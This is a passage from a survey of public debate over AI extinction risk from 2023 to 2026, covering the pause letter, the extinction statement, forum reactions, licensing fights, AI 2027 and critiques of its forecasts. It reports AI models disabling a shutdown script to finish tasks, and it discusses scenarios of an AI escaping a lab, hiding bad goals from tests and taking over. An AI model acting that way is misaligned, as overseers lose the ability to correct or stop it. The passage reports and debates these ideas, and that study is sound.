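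Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI on leave from his university, did not sign the pause letter. He wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that he could imagine a story that starts with GPT-5 and ends in catastrophe, but could equally imagine one in which GPT-5 leads to the world being saved. He did not see why the first was a thousand times more likely. Someone might still reasonably want a pause that lasts only six months, even if they thought catastrophe was the less likely outcome.

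LessWrong's readers had mixed feelings about the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger popular there, was happy about it on balance. But he wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that its standard for approving new systems would be hard to meet, and he complained about people mixing up extinction risk with ordinary AI safety.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no lab paused. That September, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, because they were in a "race to the bottom".

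Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* on 29 March, he wrote that if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. A 2023 thread of the same name on Slashdot, an older forum for programmers, reprinted his complaint that engineers hold a bridge for a few thousand cars to a higher standard than AI. He wanted an international agreement to close every large computing cluster used to train AI and to limit the computing power anyone could use, with no exceptions for armies. Governments would lower the limit as training methods improved, track every graphics chip sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

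People remembered the airstrike. On Hacker News the article got 219 points and 404 comments. Under the published ranking code, a story with those totals keeps only $(219/404)^2$, or about 29 percent, of its score, so the arguing in the comments probably helped push the article off the front page. When someone posted it again two years later, one commenter called Yudkowsky "the best hype man for AI", and another complained that he was not radical enough.

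### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but he no longer did. He told the paper that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The Slashdot story *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'Godfather of AI', Leaves Google and Warns of Danger* drew 123 comments.

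Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but he did sign the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco, published on 30 May. It called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Its introduction explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the list of names should create common knowledge that many experts shared this concern. A researcher might keep such worries private for fear that colleagues will laugh, but that fear makes less sense once hundreds of them have signed in public.

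According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun did not. This time the organisers checked the names by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

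The extinction statement contained no call for a pause, a law or a new agency, and a person could sign it without thinking extinction likely. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance can still rank it beside pandemics, because 1 percent of 8 billion lives is 80 million. Cegłowski's earlier objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical stakes does not apply to a probability as large as 1 percent. Still, readers could easily assume that the signatories expected extinction.

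Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that before any highly intelligent, belligerent machines there would be somewhat less intelligent and belligerent ones, and before those "the really grumpy machines". Schneier still worried about robots, because they act on the physical world and one flaw can break every machine of the same kind. He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

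Politicians noticed the extinction statement. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. A US federal research plan called for work on "existential risk", a few months after the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about AI extinction.

### The forum threads

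The statement reached the front page of Hacker News, where the most common objection was that the labs wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. The same suspicion dominated a smaller thread that spring, *Why is OpenAI pushing for regulation so much?*, where foadm called the dangers "ridiculously overstated" and asked how AI could lead to something horrible and what OpenAI really wanted.

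All five people who answered suggested that OpenAI wanted to hold back competitors. ftxbro added a milder possibility, that OpenAI expected regulation anyway and wanted the regulators' good will. Peritract said that "none of the robot god stuff is real" and made the fear marketing charge, that warnings also drum up excitement. Bostonian quoted Adam Smith on tradesmen who meet for merriment and end up conspiring to raise prices, but admitted that this view was cynical and could not be proved. None of them really took up foadm's first question, how a disaster would happen, probably because the thread's title asked about motives and attracted people with theories about them.

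SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking LessWrong, was somewhat divided. In *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, a user who liked the jokes but still took AI risk seriously asked whether the signatories were all mistaken or lying. By a rough count, eleven top-level comments survive in the archive, grouped below.

| Position | Comments |
|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, or nobody can rule it out | 4 |
| The claim of extinction is wrong or lacks evidence | 3 |
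| Present harms matter more | 2 |
| Money explains the warnings | 2 |

The largest group, of four, disagreed with the forum's usual line, although one of them thought that predicting extinction revealed more about the predictor than about the technology. The replies were heavily against them. The moderators then locked the thread, writing that it had become "a worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club", and one defender of the extinction argument reported being banned. The counts are therefore a poor guide to what SneerClub's members believed, and even less reliable for programmers.

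Hinton's reputation did not impress the regulars. One asked why inventing a training technique should qualify him to speak about risk, and recalled his advice to stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Another wrote that a perpetual motion machine does not become more plausible because a physics professor talks about it. These are decent reasons not to defer to Hinton, but dozens of less famous AI researchers also signed. A user who knew the work of two of them pointed out that those two did not work on AI safety and had no reason to hype it.

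The longest exchange was about who had the burden of proof. A defender of Yudkowsky said that calling extinction possible is a weaker claim than calling it impossible, so the sceptics should prove theirs. An opponent replied that Yudkowsky had gone far beyond "possible", since he thought doom nearly certain and wanted governments to risk nuclear war to prevent it. The opponent had the stronger argument about the *Time* article, because Yudkowsky called for enormous sacrifices in it. The Center for AI Safety's sentence needs much less support, but the regulars rarely distinguished it from the article.

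The same opponent denied that anything yet showed instrumental convergence, arguing that animals eat because they are hungry, without working out that food will help them reach some other goal, and that people who do understand this still eat badly. A paperclip maximizer might likewise get distracted by making a few paperclips now. The objection was a good one in 2023, when the idea rested almost entirely on theory. Two years later Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a shutdown script to finish their tasks. The tests were artificial, but the behaviour was consistent with the theory.

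Only three top-level comments survive in a second thread, *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say*. One listed the signatories, one complained that somebody had already posted the news, and one mocked elites for discovering global cooperation only when they feel threatened themselves. A reply described the change of mood rather well, saying that extinction was still not a mainstream position but was "just no longer considered a laughable one."

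### Researchers who saw no path to extinction

Andrew Ng had not changed his mind since his joke about Mars. In April 2023 he and LeCun held a public conversation against the pause, and in June he wrote that he had asked people how AI could kill everyone and found their answers vague. He said he could not prove that AI would never do it, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not lead aliens to come and wipe us out. This is a fair answer to someone who says only that extinction is possible, but it does not address a chain of reasons like Bostrom's. Ng also thought that AI would help people survive pandemics and climate change, so slowing it down would mean more deaths.

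LeCun objected that nobody had a design for even a dog-level AI, so it was too early to discuss how to make a superhuman one safe. He thought current language models were the wrong starting point and that engineers would build goals into future systems. He and Hinton had shared a prize for the same work and watched the same progress, so their disagreement makes it hard to settle the question by asking experts. In surveys, AI researchers' probability estimates also varied widely.

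Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* made the fullest argument that people would have time to step in. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would want to keep people alive until machines ran the entire economy. They said people would pass many checkpoints before then and could stop at any of them. A SneerClub commenter made a similar argument in everyday terms, saying that an AI trying to copy itself out of a lab would need to rent servers, so the finance department would ask about the bill, the IT department would ask about the emails, and a bank would ask for a physical address.

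*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds the later checkpoints in this reasoning unconvincing. It argues, much as Gray did in reply to Cegłowski, that a superintelligence would by definition outperform people at persuasion and planning too, so it could talk its way past each obstacle. This holds for a fully superhuman system, but it depends on the definition. A system only slightly cleverer than the finance department might well get caught, and people would then know what they were dealing with. Much therefore depends on how quickly systems go from slightly cleverer than people to fully superhuman.

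The paper also examines the claim that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, and that fixing those faults would be enough. A version on SneerClub held that the real risks needed only "human negligence, envy, hate, and stupidity". The paper argues that if every technological disaster counts as human failure, the claim is trivially true and useless as advice. Someone would still have to study the disasters to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most.

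### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another group of critics cared less about whether extinction was possible than about the effects of talking about it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had pushed out in 2020, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The pause letter cited it to support a warning about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender answered that the letter was "dripping with AI hype", since their paper had made no such claim. In a joint reply, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues said that the harms came from people and companies, and named worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power.

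On SneerClub, a commenter compared people who ignored Gebru's work to someone who thinks clean water for Flint, Michigan, is boring but clean water for Mars is essential. Another user said the believers might expect AI to change so fast that any solution to today's problems would soon be obsolete, as if everyone were about to leave Flint for Mars anyway.

The complaint that extinction talk distracts people can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. Such talk might draw attention away from present harms, take money from the people who work on them, or lead legislators to write the wrong laws. Critics in 2023 usually asserted all three at once, though the *Noema* article at least described how the distraction could happen. People have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic danger can crowd out duller ones. That is plausible,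 but a dramatic danger could equally make people curious about everything else AI does.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

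This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a person has a fixed amount of worry, but weaker evidence against the others. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the coverage in 2023 lasted for months. Someone can also say that discrimination matters a great deal and still click only on stories about killer machines. And the participants were members of the public, while the critics were mostly worried about legislators, editors and funders.

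Google search data show roughly what people looked up. Searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation higher after the spring of 2023 than between ChatGPT's launch and the pause letter. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by about half as much, and searches for autonomous weapons fell. But interest in AI was growing generally, so searches for these topics might have been even higher without the talk of extinction.

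Testing the claim about money would require records from funders who could have paid for either kind of work, and an estimate of what they would otherwise have funded. The available records show no collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often decide on grants months ahead, so the talk in spring 2023 may have come too late to affect these decisions.

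The evidence is most mixed for the claim about legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive" in the same month that she warned that talk of hypothetical extinction shifts resources and "legislative attention". Sunak's AI Safety Summit fits her warning better, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with matters close to extinction. The organisers argued that existing national and international bodies could handle the other harms. Neither event shows what officials would have done without the statement. Finding out would require knowing which bills or inquiries they dropped to make room.

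*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the objection into premises and finds it "largely unsupported". The objection usually assumes that extinction talk increased investment in AI, but the paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It also notes that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. It concedes that some distraction may occur, since work on one danger sometimes does little for the other.

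The paper's reasoning is careful, but some of its examples are thin. To show that companies care about present harms, it mentions that Google's chief executive called inaccurate and biased images from the company's AI model "unacceptable" and that Google took the feature offline. Most companies would do the same in a scandal. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The paper's best point is that attention is not always zero-sum, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support it.

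Critics often added that the distraction suited large technology companies. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also argued in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. Meta was fighting rules on powerful models at the time, so the distraction argument served its interests too.

### Licences and open models

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. He said he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). This alarmed people who ran models on their own computers more than anything else that spring.

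They reasoned that a licence would burden small developers more than large companies. If it cost $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion to spend would lose 0.05 percent of its budget, while a startup with $5 million would lose everything. A volunteer who improves a free model and gives it away has no budget. One user replying to foadm linked to a leaked memo in which a Google engineer had warned that free models were catching up with Google's own. The user concluded that OpenAI wanted to "wipe out open source AI models". On SneerClub, a user who favoured regulating AI still called a government licence to run machine-learning models "insane".

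The investor Marc Andreessen accused the labs of self-interest, warning of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Fortune pointed out that venture capitalists like him also stood to gain if startups could challenge the leading labs.

Jeremy Howard teaches programmers machine learning through the free courses of fast.ai. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he expected strict licensing and surveillance to fail or backfire, and to concentrate power among those allowed to use the best models. He thought such measures could undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment, and wanted openness and wide consultation instead. Even if every lab is sincere, a rule that only a few companies may train powerful AI leaves those companies very powerful, which ought to trouble people who fear misuse. But a model released for anyone to download cannot be recalled, so Howard's remedy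 could be dangerous if the extinction argument is right about what such models might do.

A threshold on training computation is one way to spare small developers. Biden's order required companies to report on general models only if training used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used. This addresses the worry about volunteers for a while, but ordinary projects could reach the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

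Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, argued in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023) that a company may want a government's help to corner a market while resisting rules that make its product safe. On this view, OpenAI asked for future rules about superintelligence to avoid stricter rules on what it was already selling.

Later events fit Bryson's suspicion better than the fear of a licensing cartel. Congress never created the agency that Altman proposed, and companies kept releasing models that anyone could download. Eight days after his testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act, though he soon took this back. Tech Policy Press reports that by 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft were spending millions on lobbying in Washington, and that a European code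 of practice for AI ended up much weaker. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that safety rules on any new technology are open to capture, so the danger remains. But a company that wanted heavy regulation to keep out rivals would have had little reason to lobby so hard for lighter rules.

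## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement explained how AI might kill everyone, and Andrew Ng had complained that he got vague answers when he asked. Two publications in 2025 went into much more detail. AI 2027, a long scenario published online on 3 April, goes through the next few years almost month by month and comes with forecasting models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that came out in September, argues from general principles and gives no dates.

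### The scenario and the book

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, led the team that wrote AI 2027. People took his forecasts seriously because of a 2021 blog post in which he imagined the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, discussed that post in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He admitted it got some things wrong, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came, but thought most of it had held up. In AI 2027, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. They pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the best American model, and both countries neglect safety to keep up with each other. Readers choose between two endings. In one, a misaligned AI kills everyone once it has automated enough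 of the economy to manage without people. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps control of its AI, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

Yudkowsky wrote the book with Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody knows what goals this produces. Evolution shaped people to seek out energy, for example, but people invented sweeteners that contain none. They conclude that a superintelligence would likewise want things its makers never intended, and that humans could not stop it from using up what they need to live. They compare this prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without knowing where each molecule will go. They tell a story about an AI called Sable that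 escapes and kills everyone, but only as an illustration. They want a treaty to halt the work, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspection.

Every detail in *AI 2027* makes its story less likely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said on the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had given perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI in the story ends up with, such as power and survival for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by leaving the details open, but this gives readers much less to check.

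Kokotajlo and Alexander promoted AI 2027 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Alexander compared himself to a Hollywood actor brought along to help an aid expert talk about a famine. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and a YouTube video about the scenario later drew millions of views. Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which summarises a Guardian article. Kokotajlo later appeared on Joe Rogan's show. Gary Marcus called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", as reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

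MIRI sold the book more conventionally. It asked LessWrong's readers to order early, because advance orders count towards first-week sales and help a book onto bestseller lists. The book made the New York Times list, and Yudkowsky discussed it on Ezra Klein's podcast. The actor Stephen Fry and the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke endorsed it, as did Bruce Schneier, who had decided two years earlier that he should stop signing group statements about AI.

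### Hacker News on AI 2027

Tenoke (2025) posted the scenario to Hacker News on the day it came out. The thread, also called *AI 2027*, reached 949 points and 621 comments, compared with 219 points for Yudkowsky's earlier article in *Time*. It had more points than comments, so the published code's penalty on heated discussions would not have applied to it.

The user ahofmann called everything in the scenario "horse manure", predicted that language models would improve somewhat but remain tools, and promised to check back in two years. ahofmann, who writes ordinary business software, had worried about losing work when GPT-4 came out but now spent time cleaning up "good-looking garbage" that colleagues had generated. Tenoke asked where progress was supposed to stop, and why. PollardsRho answered that cars have become much more efficient in 50 years, but nobody concludes that they will soon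 run without fuel. By contrast, abecedarius, who had once posted a prediction of what AI would be able to do in five years, said that models had passed it after about three and a half.

Aurornis made the best-known objection to the scenario in a reply to mchusma, who was amused that even the "slowdown" ending has a cure for ageing by 2030. Aurornis wrote that the authors had drawn the curve they wanted, "put some milestones on it" and imagined what would happen if it continued. A LessWrong commenter later gave a kinder account, in which the authors' expectations also did not come from the curve. The commenter guessed that they started from general arguments, wrote scenarios that seemed to follow from them, and then used the forecasts to check that nothing broke too sharply with existing trends.

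A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, made the argument without a curve. The commenter gave more than a 20 percent chance that labs would fully automate research engineering within a few years. Humans working unaided might then need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research, and the AI engineers would shorten that time. A critic can dispute either estimate, but the complaint about how the curve was drawn does not apply to them.

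Aurornis also accused AI 2027 of ignoring physical limits such as the difficulty of manufacturing chips, and siliconc0w thought nobody could build enough power supply by 2027. joshjob42 had read the scenario's supplement on computing power and replied that it mostly continued recent growth, with spending rising about tenfold in two and a half years. joshjob42 read it as giving the leading company 10,000 very large chips for running its AI in late 2027, each able to run about 5,000 copies at human speed, or 50 million in all.

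joshjob42 thought the weak point was how much computing power a human-level AI needs, which could easily be 10 to 100 times more than the authors assumed, or even 1,000 times. At 1,000 times more, the same chips would still run 50,000 copies, which is a very large research staff. The shortage of chips is therefore a weaker objection than it looks, provided that somebody can train such a model at all. tsurba, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that. tsurba thought that training data, model size, easy algorithmic ideas and buildable computing power were all close to the end of their steep growth, and looked forward to finding out in two years "how wrong was I".

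Alexander answered the objection about physical limits in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He wrote that about half of AI's progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would be five times as fast with no extra chips. But researchers also need chips to test their algorithms. The AI 2027 team had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and the same chips, and most said somewhat faster. The scenario depends on these modest gains compounding into superintelligence within about a year, and a survey of guesses is weak evidence that they would. Alexander's precedent for rapidly converting factories was Willow Run, the Ford plant that was making a bomber every hour three years after the US government asked for it. The scenario has superintelligence manage a similar conversion of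 industry in one year, though Alexander admitted he was sceptical of this.

Other commenters thought *AI 2027* repeated companies' promises. boringg compared AI to fusion power, promised for decades, and asked why forecasts by "people with highly vested interests" should do any better. resource0x said that such articles seemed to appear whenever technology shares fell. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique discussed on LessWrong, contains a more careful version of this argument. When a commenter there objected that Kokotajlo had quit OpenAI over safety, SE Gyges answered that a person can leave over one serious disagreement and keep most of the company's other assumptions. That is true and a good reason to check those assumptions, but it does not show which of them are false. One Hacker News user said, conversely, that many people on the site had a financial incentive to deny the danger.

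### The critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast behind the scenario. titotal had read the forecast's code as well as its explanation, and concentrated on when a lab would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

The simpler of the forecasters' two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. A model has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters began with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought it would need a month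 and a half.

They then had to decide how the doublings would continue. They gave roughly 40 percent to a constant doubling time and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then $n$ doublings on this curve take

$$T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10T(1 - 0.9^n)$$

This can never exceed $10T$, or 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten years. It counts 2,000 working hours in a year and leaves out any help AI gives researchers.

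| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts with a horizon 60 billion times shorter reaches the goal only eight months later. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full AI 2027 simulation. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

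The steepening curve was the main reason the simpler method gave early dates, and the evidence for it was weak. AI 2027 gave the 10 percent figure no uncertainty range. It argued that a year-long task might not need many skills beyond those for a week-long one, so later doublings would be easier. titotal doubted this, because far less training material exists for year-long projects. AI 2027 also supported the curve by arguing that labs were releasing models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, so this counted against the curve, and the authors withdrew the argument.

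The model then makes both curves steeper because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research as it improves, so even the "exponential" curve bends upwards. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress was already 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress was 3 to 30 percent.

The authors preferred their second method, which depends less on the shape of the curve. It first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and then adds time for several further obstacles. Their write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used dates the forecasters had entered, which Lifland said the curve had informed. Their guesses about the later obstacles also had little data behind them. In Lifland's version, removing AI's help with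 research moved the median date four years later.

titotal found one more problem, in a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared to show new AI models keeping up with the forecast. The simulations had not produced the graph, and its caption gave 15 percent where the model used 10. titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

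Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the mistakes and apologised for the graph. They still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's updated model put the chance at roughly 25 to 40 percent, and they said it would stay above 10 percent without built-in superexponential growth. Their fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the errors add up to a bad model. They also called their forecast the "least bad" available. *The practical value of flawed models* makes a similar defence but accepts that the curve was strange.

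People have to plan for the future even with poor models, but titotal was right that the mathematics added less than it seemed to. One LessWrong commenter described the method as doing the math, then "burning the math and going with your gut", but still gave the authors' intuitions some weight because of their track record. Readers could reasonably do the same. Those who took the graphs for a plain extrapolation of data misunderstood them.

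### Why the title misled people

The authors did not expect superintelligence by 2027. In the website's first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they wrote that the scenario shows "something like our mode" and that their median dates were later. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent. Suppose someone gives 10 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and spreads the rest across later years and never. The mode is then 2027 and the median falls in 2029, with only a 30 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

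AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander told his readers at the launch to think of the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The team had kept 2027 partly because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and partly, Alexander wrote, "because it would be annoying to change".

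Many people saw the title but never saw the footnote. Kokotajlo had first wanted to call the scenario "What 2027 Looks Like", though he later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Critics on LessWrong said a title should be the best possible summary, because it is all many people will remember. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered changing the title but thought doing so would have significant drawbacks.

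In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for the end of the world. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, complained that reporters had compared the old mode with new medians, which produces a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. But the forecasts had also changed. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The Independent's figure of about a three-year delay was therefore close to the truth, although its method was wrong.

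### How readers received the book

Many LessWrong users were pleased to see the book reach a wide audience, but not all of them accepted the claim in its title. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote there that he had enjoyed most of the book but thought an AI takeover was less certain than it claims. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, objected to the book's comparison of AI training to evolution. Evolution could not look inside a brain or plan ahead, whereas developers can test a model, see what went wrong and train it again. How much this difference helps depends on whether developers can detect a bad goal in a system that has learned to hide it.

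Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, criticised the book for doing little to defend the idea of a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get only one try, because the methods that worked on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to overpower humanity. If AI improves gradually, engineers get many tries on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. They could still miss the warning signs, but the claim that everyone dies becomes much harder to defend.

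On Hacker News, Yudkowsky's reputation hurt the book's reception. Some commenters brought up his lack of a degree and his Harry Potter fan fiction, which are irrelevant to whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

A more serious attack came from Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasting before founding Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. In the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complained that the book relies on parables and analogies, and that its thesis fits almost any evidence. A model's misbehavior supports the thesis, while a model that behaves well may be too weak to rebel or may be biding its time. Mechanize's business would suffer if the world adopted the treaty the book proposes, but the objection still deserves an answer.

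Yudkowsky set out the right standard in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If seeing something would raise your confidence in a theory, then not seeing it has to lower it. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone gives the book's thesis a 50 percent chance, and expects a test to catch a model cheating 80 percent of the time if the thesis is true and 60 percent if it is false. Catching the model raises the probability of the thesis to 57 percent, and finding nothing lowers it to 33 percent. People who cite misbehaving models in support of the book should therefore count good behaviour as evidence against it. That evidence is weaker if the model could tell it was being tested, since even a dangerous model might then behave well.

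Defenders reply that nobody can safely test the final claim, because the test would be to build a superintelligence. The same is true of the claim that a superintelligence would be harmless, so this does not favour either side. Researchers can also test some steps of the argument on today's models, which answers the criticism that no evidence can bear on it. But experiments on weaker systems cannot support the near certainty expressed in the book's title.

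### How AI 2027's predictions have done

AI 2027's predictions are dated, so people can check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
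| Leading company's annual revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI, in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Agents impressive but unreliable | Broadly correct |

In the Hacker News thread, zurfer called the single runaway leader implausible, since the companies' models were getting closer together and the lead kept changing hands. That objection has held up better than most. AI 2027 also predicted no more incidents of bad behaviour as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The authors admitted that this may have been wrong, because xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly prompted it.

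Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the score that August to 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. They judged the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", accurate and its mid-2026 section inaccurate. They acknowledged that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and that the leading American companies were less secure than in the story. The largest error concerned public attention, which had not changed in the survey they used to measure it. Alexander's prediction that AI would frighten people over hacking before biological weapons was more accurate, since Anthropic restricted a model over its hacking ability in April 2026.

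*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, also grades the predictions, giving each its own page with evidence for and against and a status such as "Ahead" or "Behind". The blog Second Thoughts disputed the 65 percent figure, partly over how much AI speeds up research, where the authors' own score was very low. They replied that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the model before publication and predicted slower progress, wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

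The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later during 2025, when many people said progress had stalled, and then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* changed Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030.

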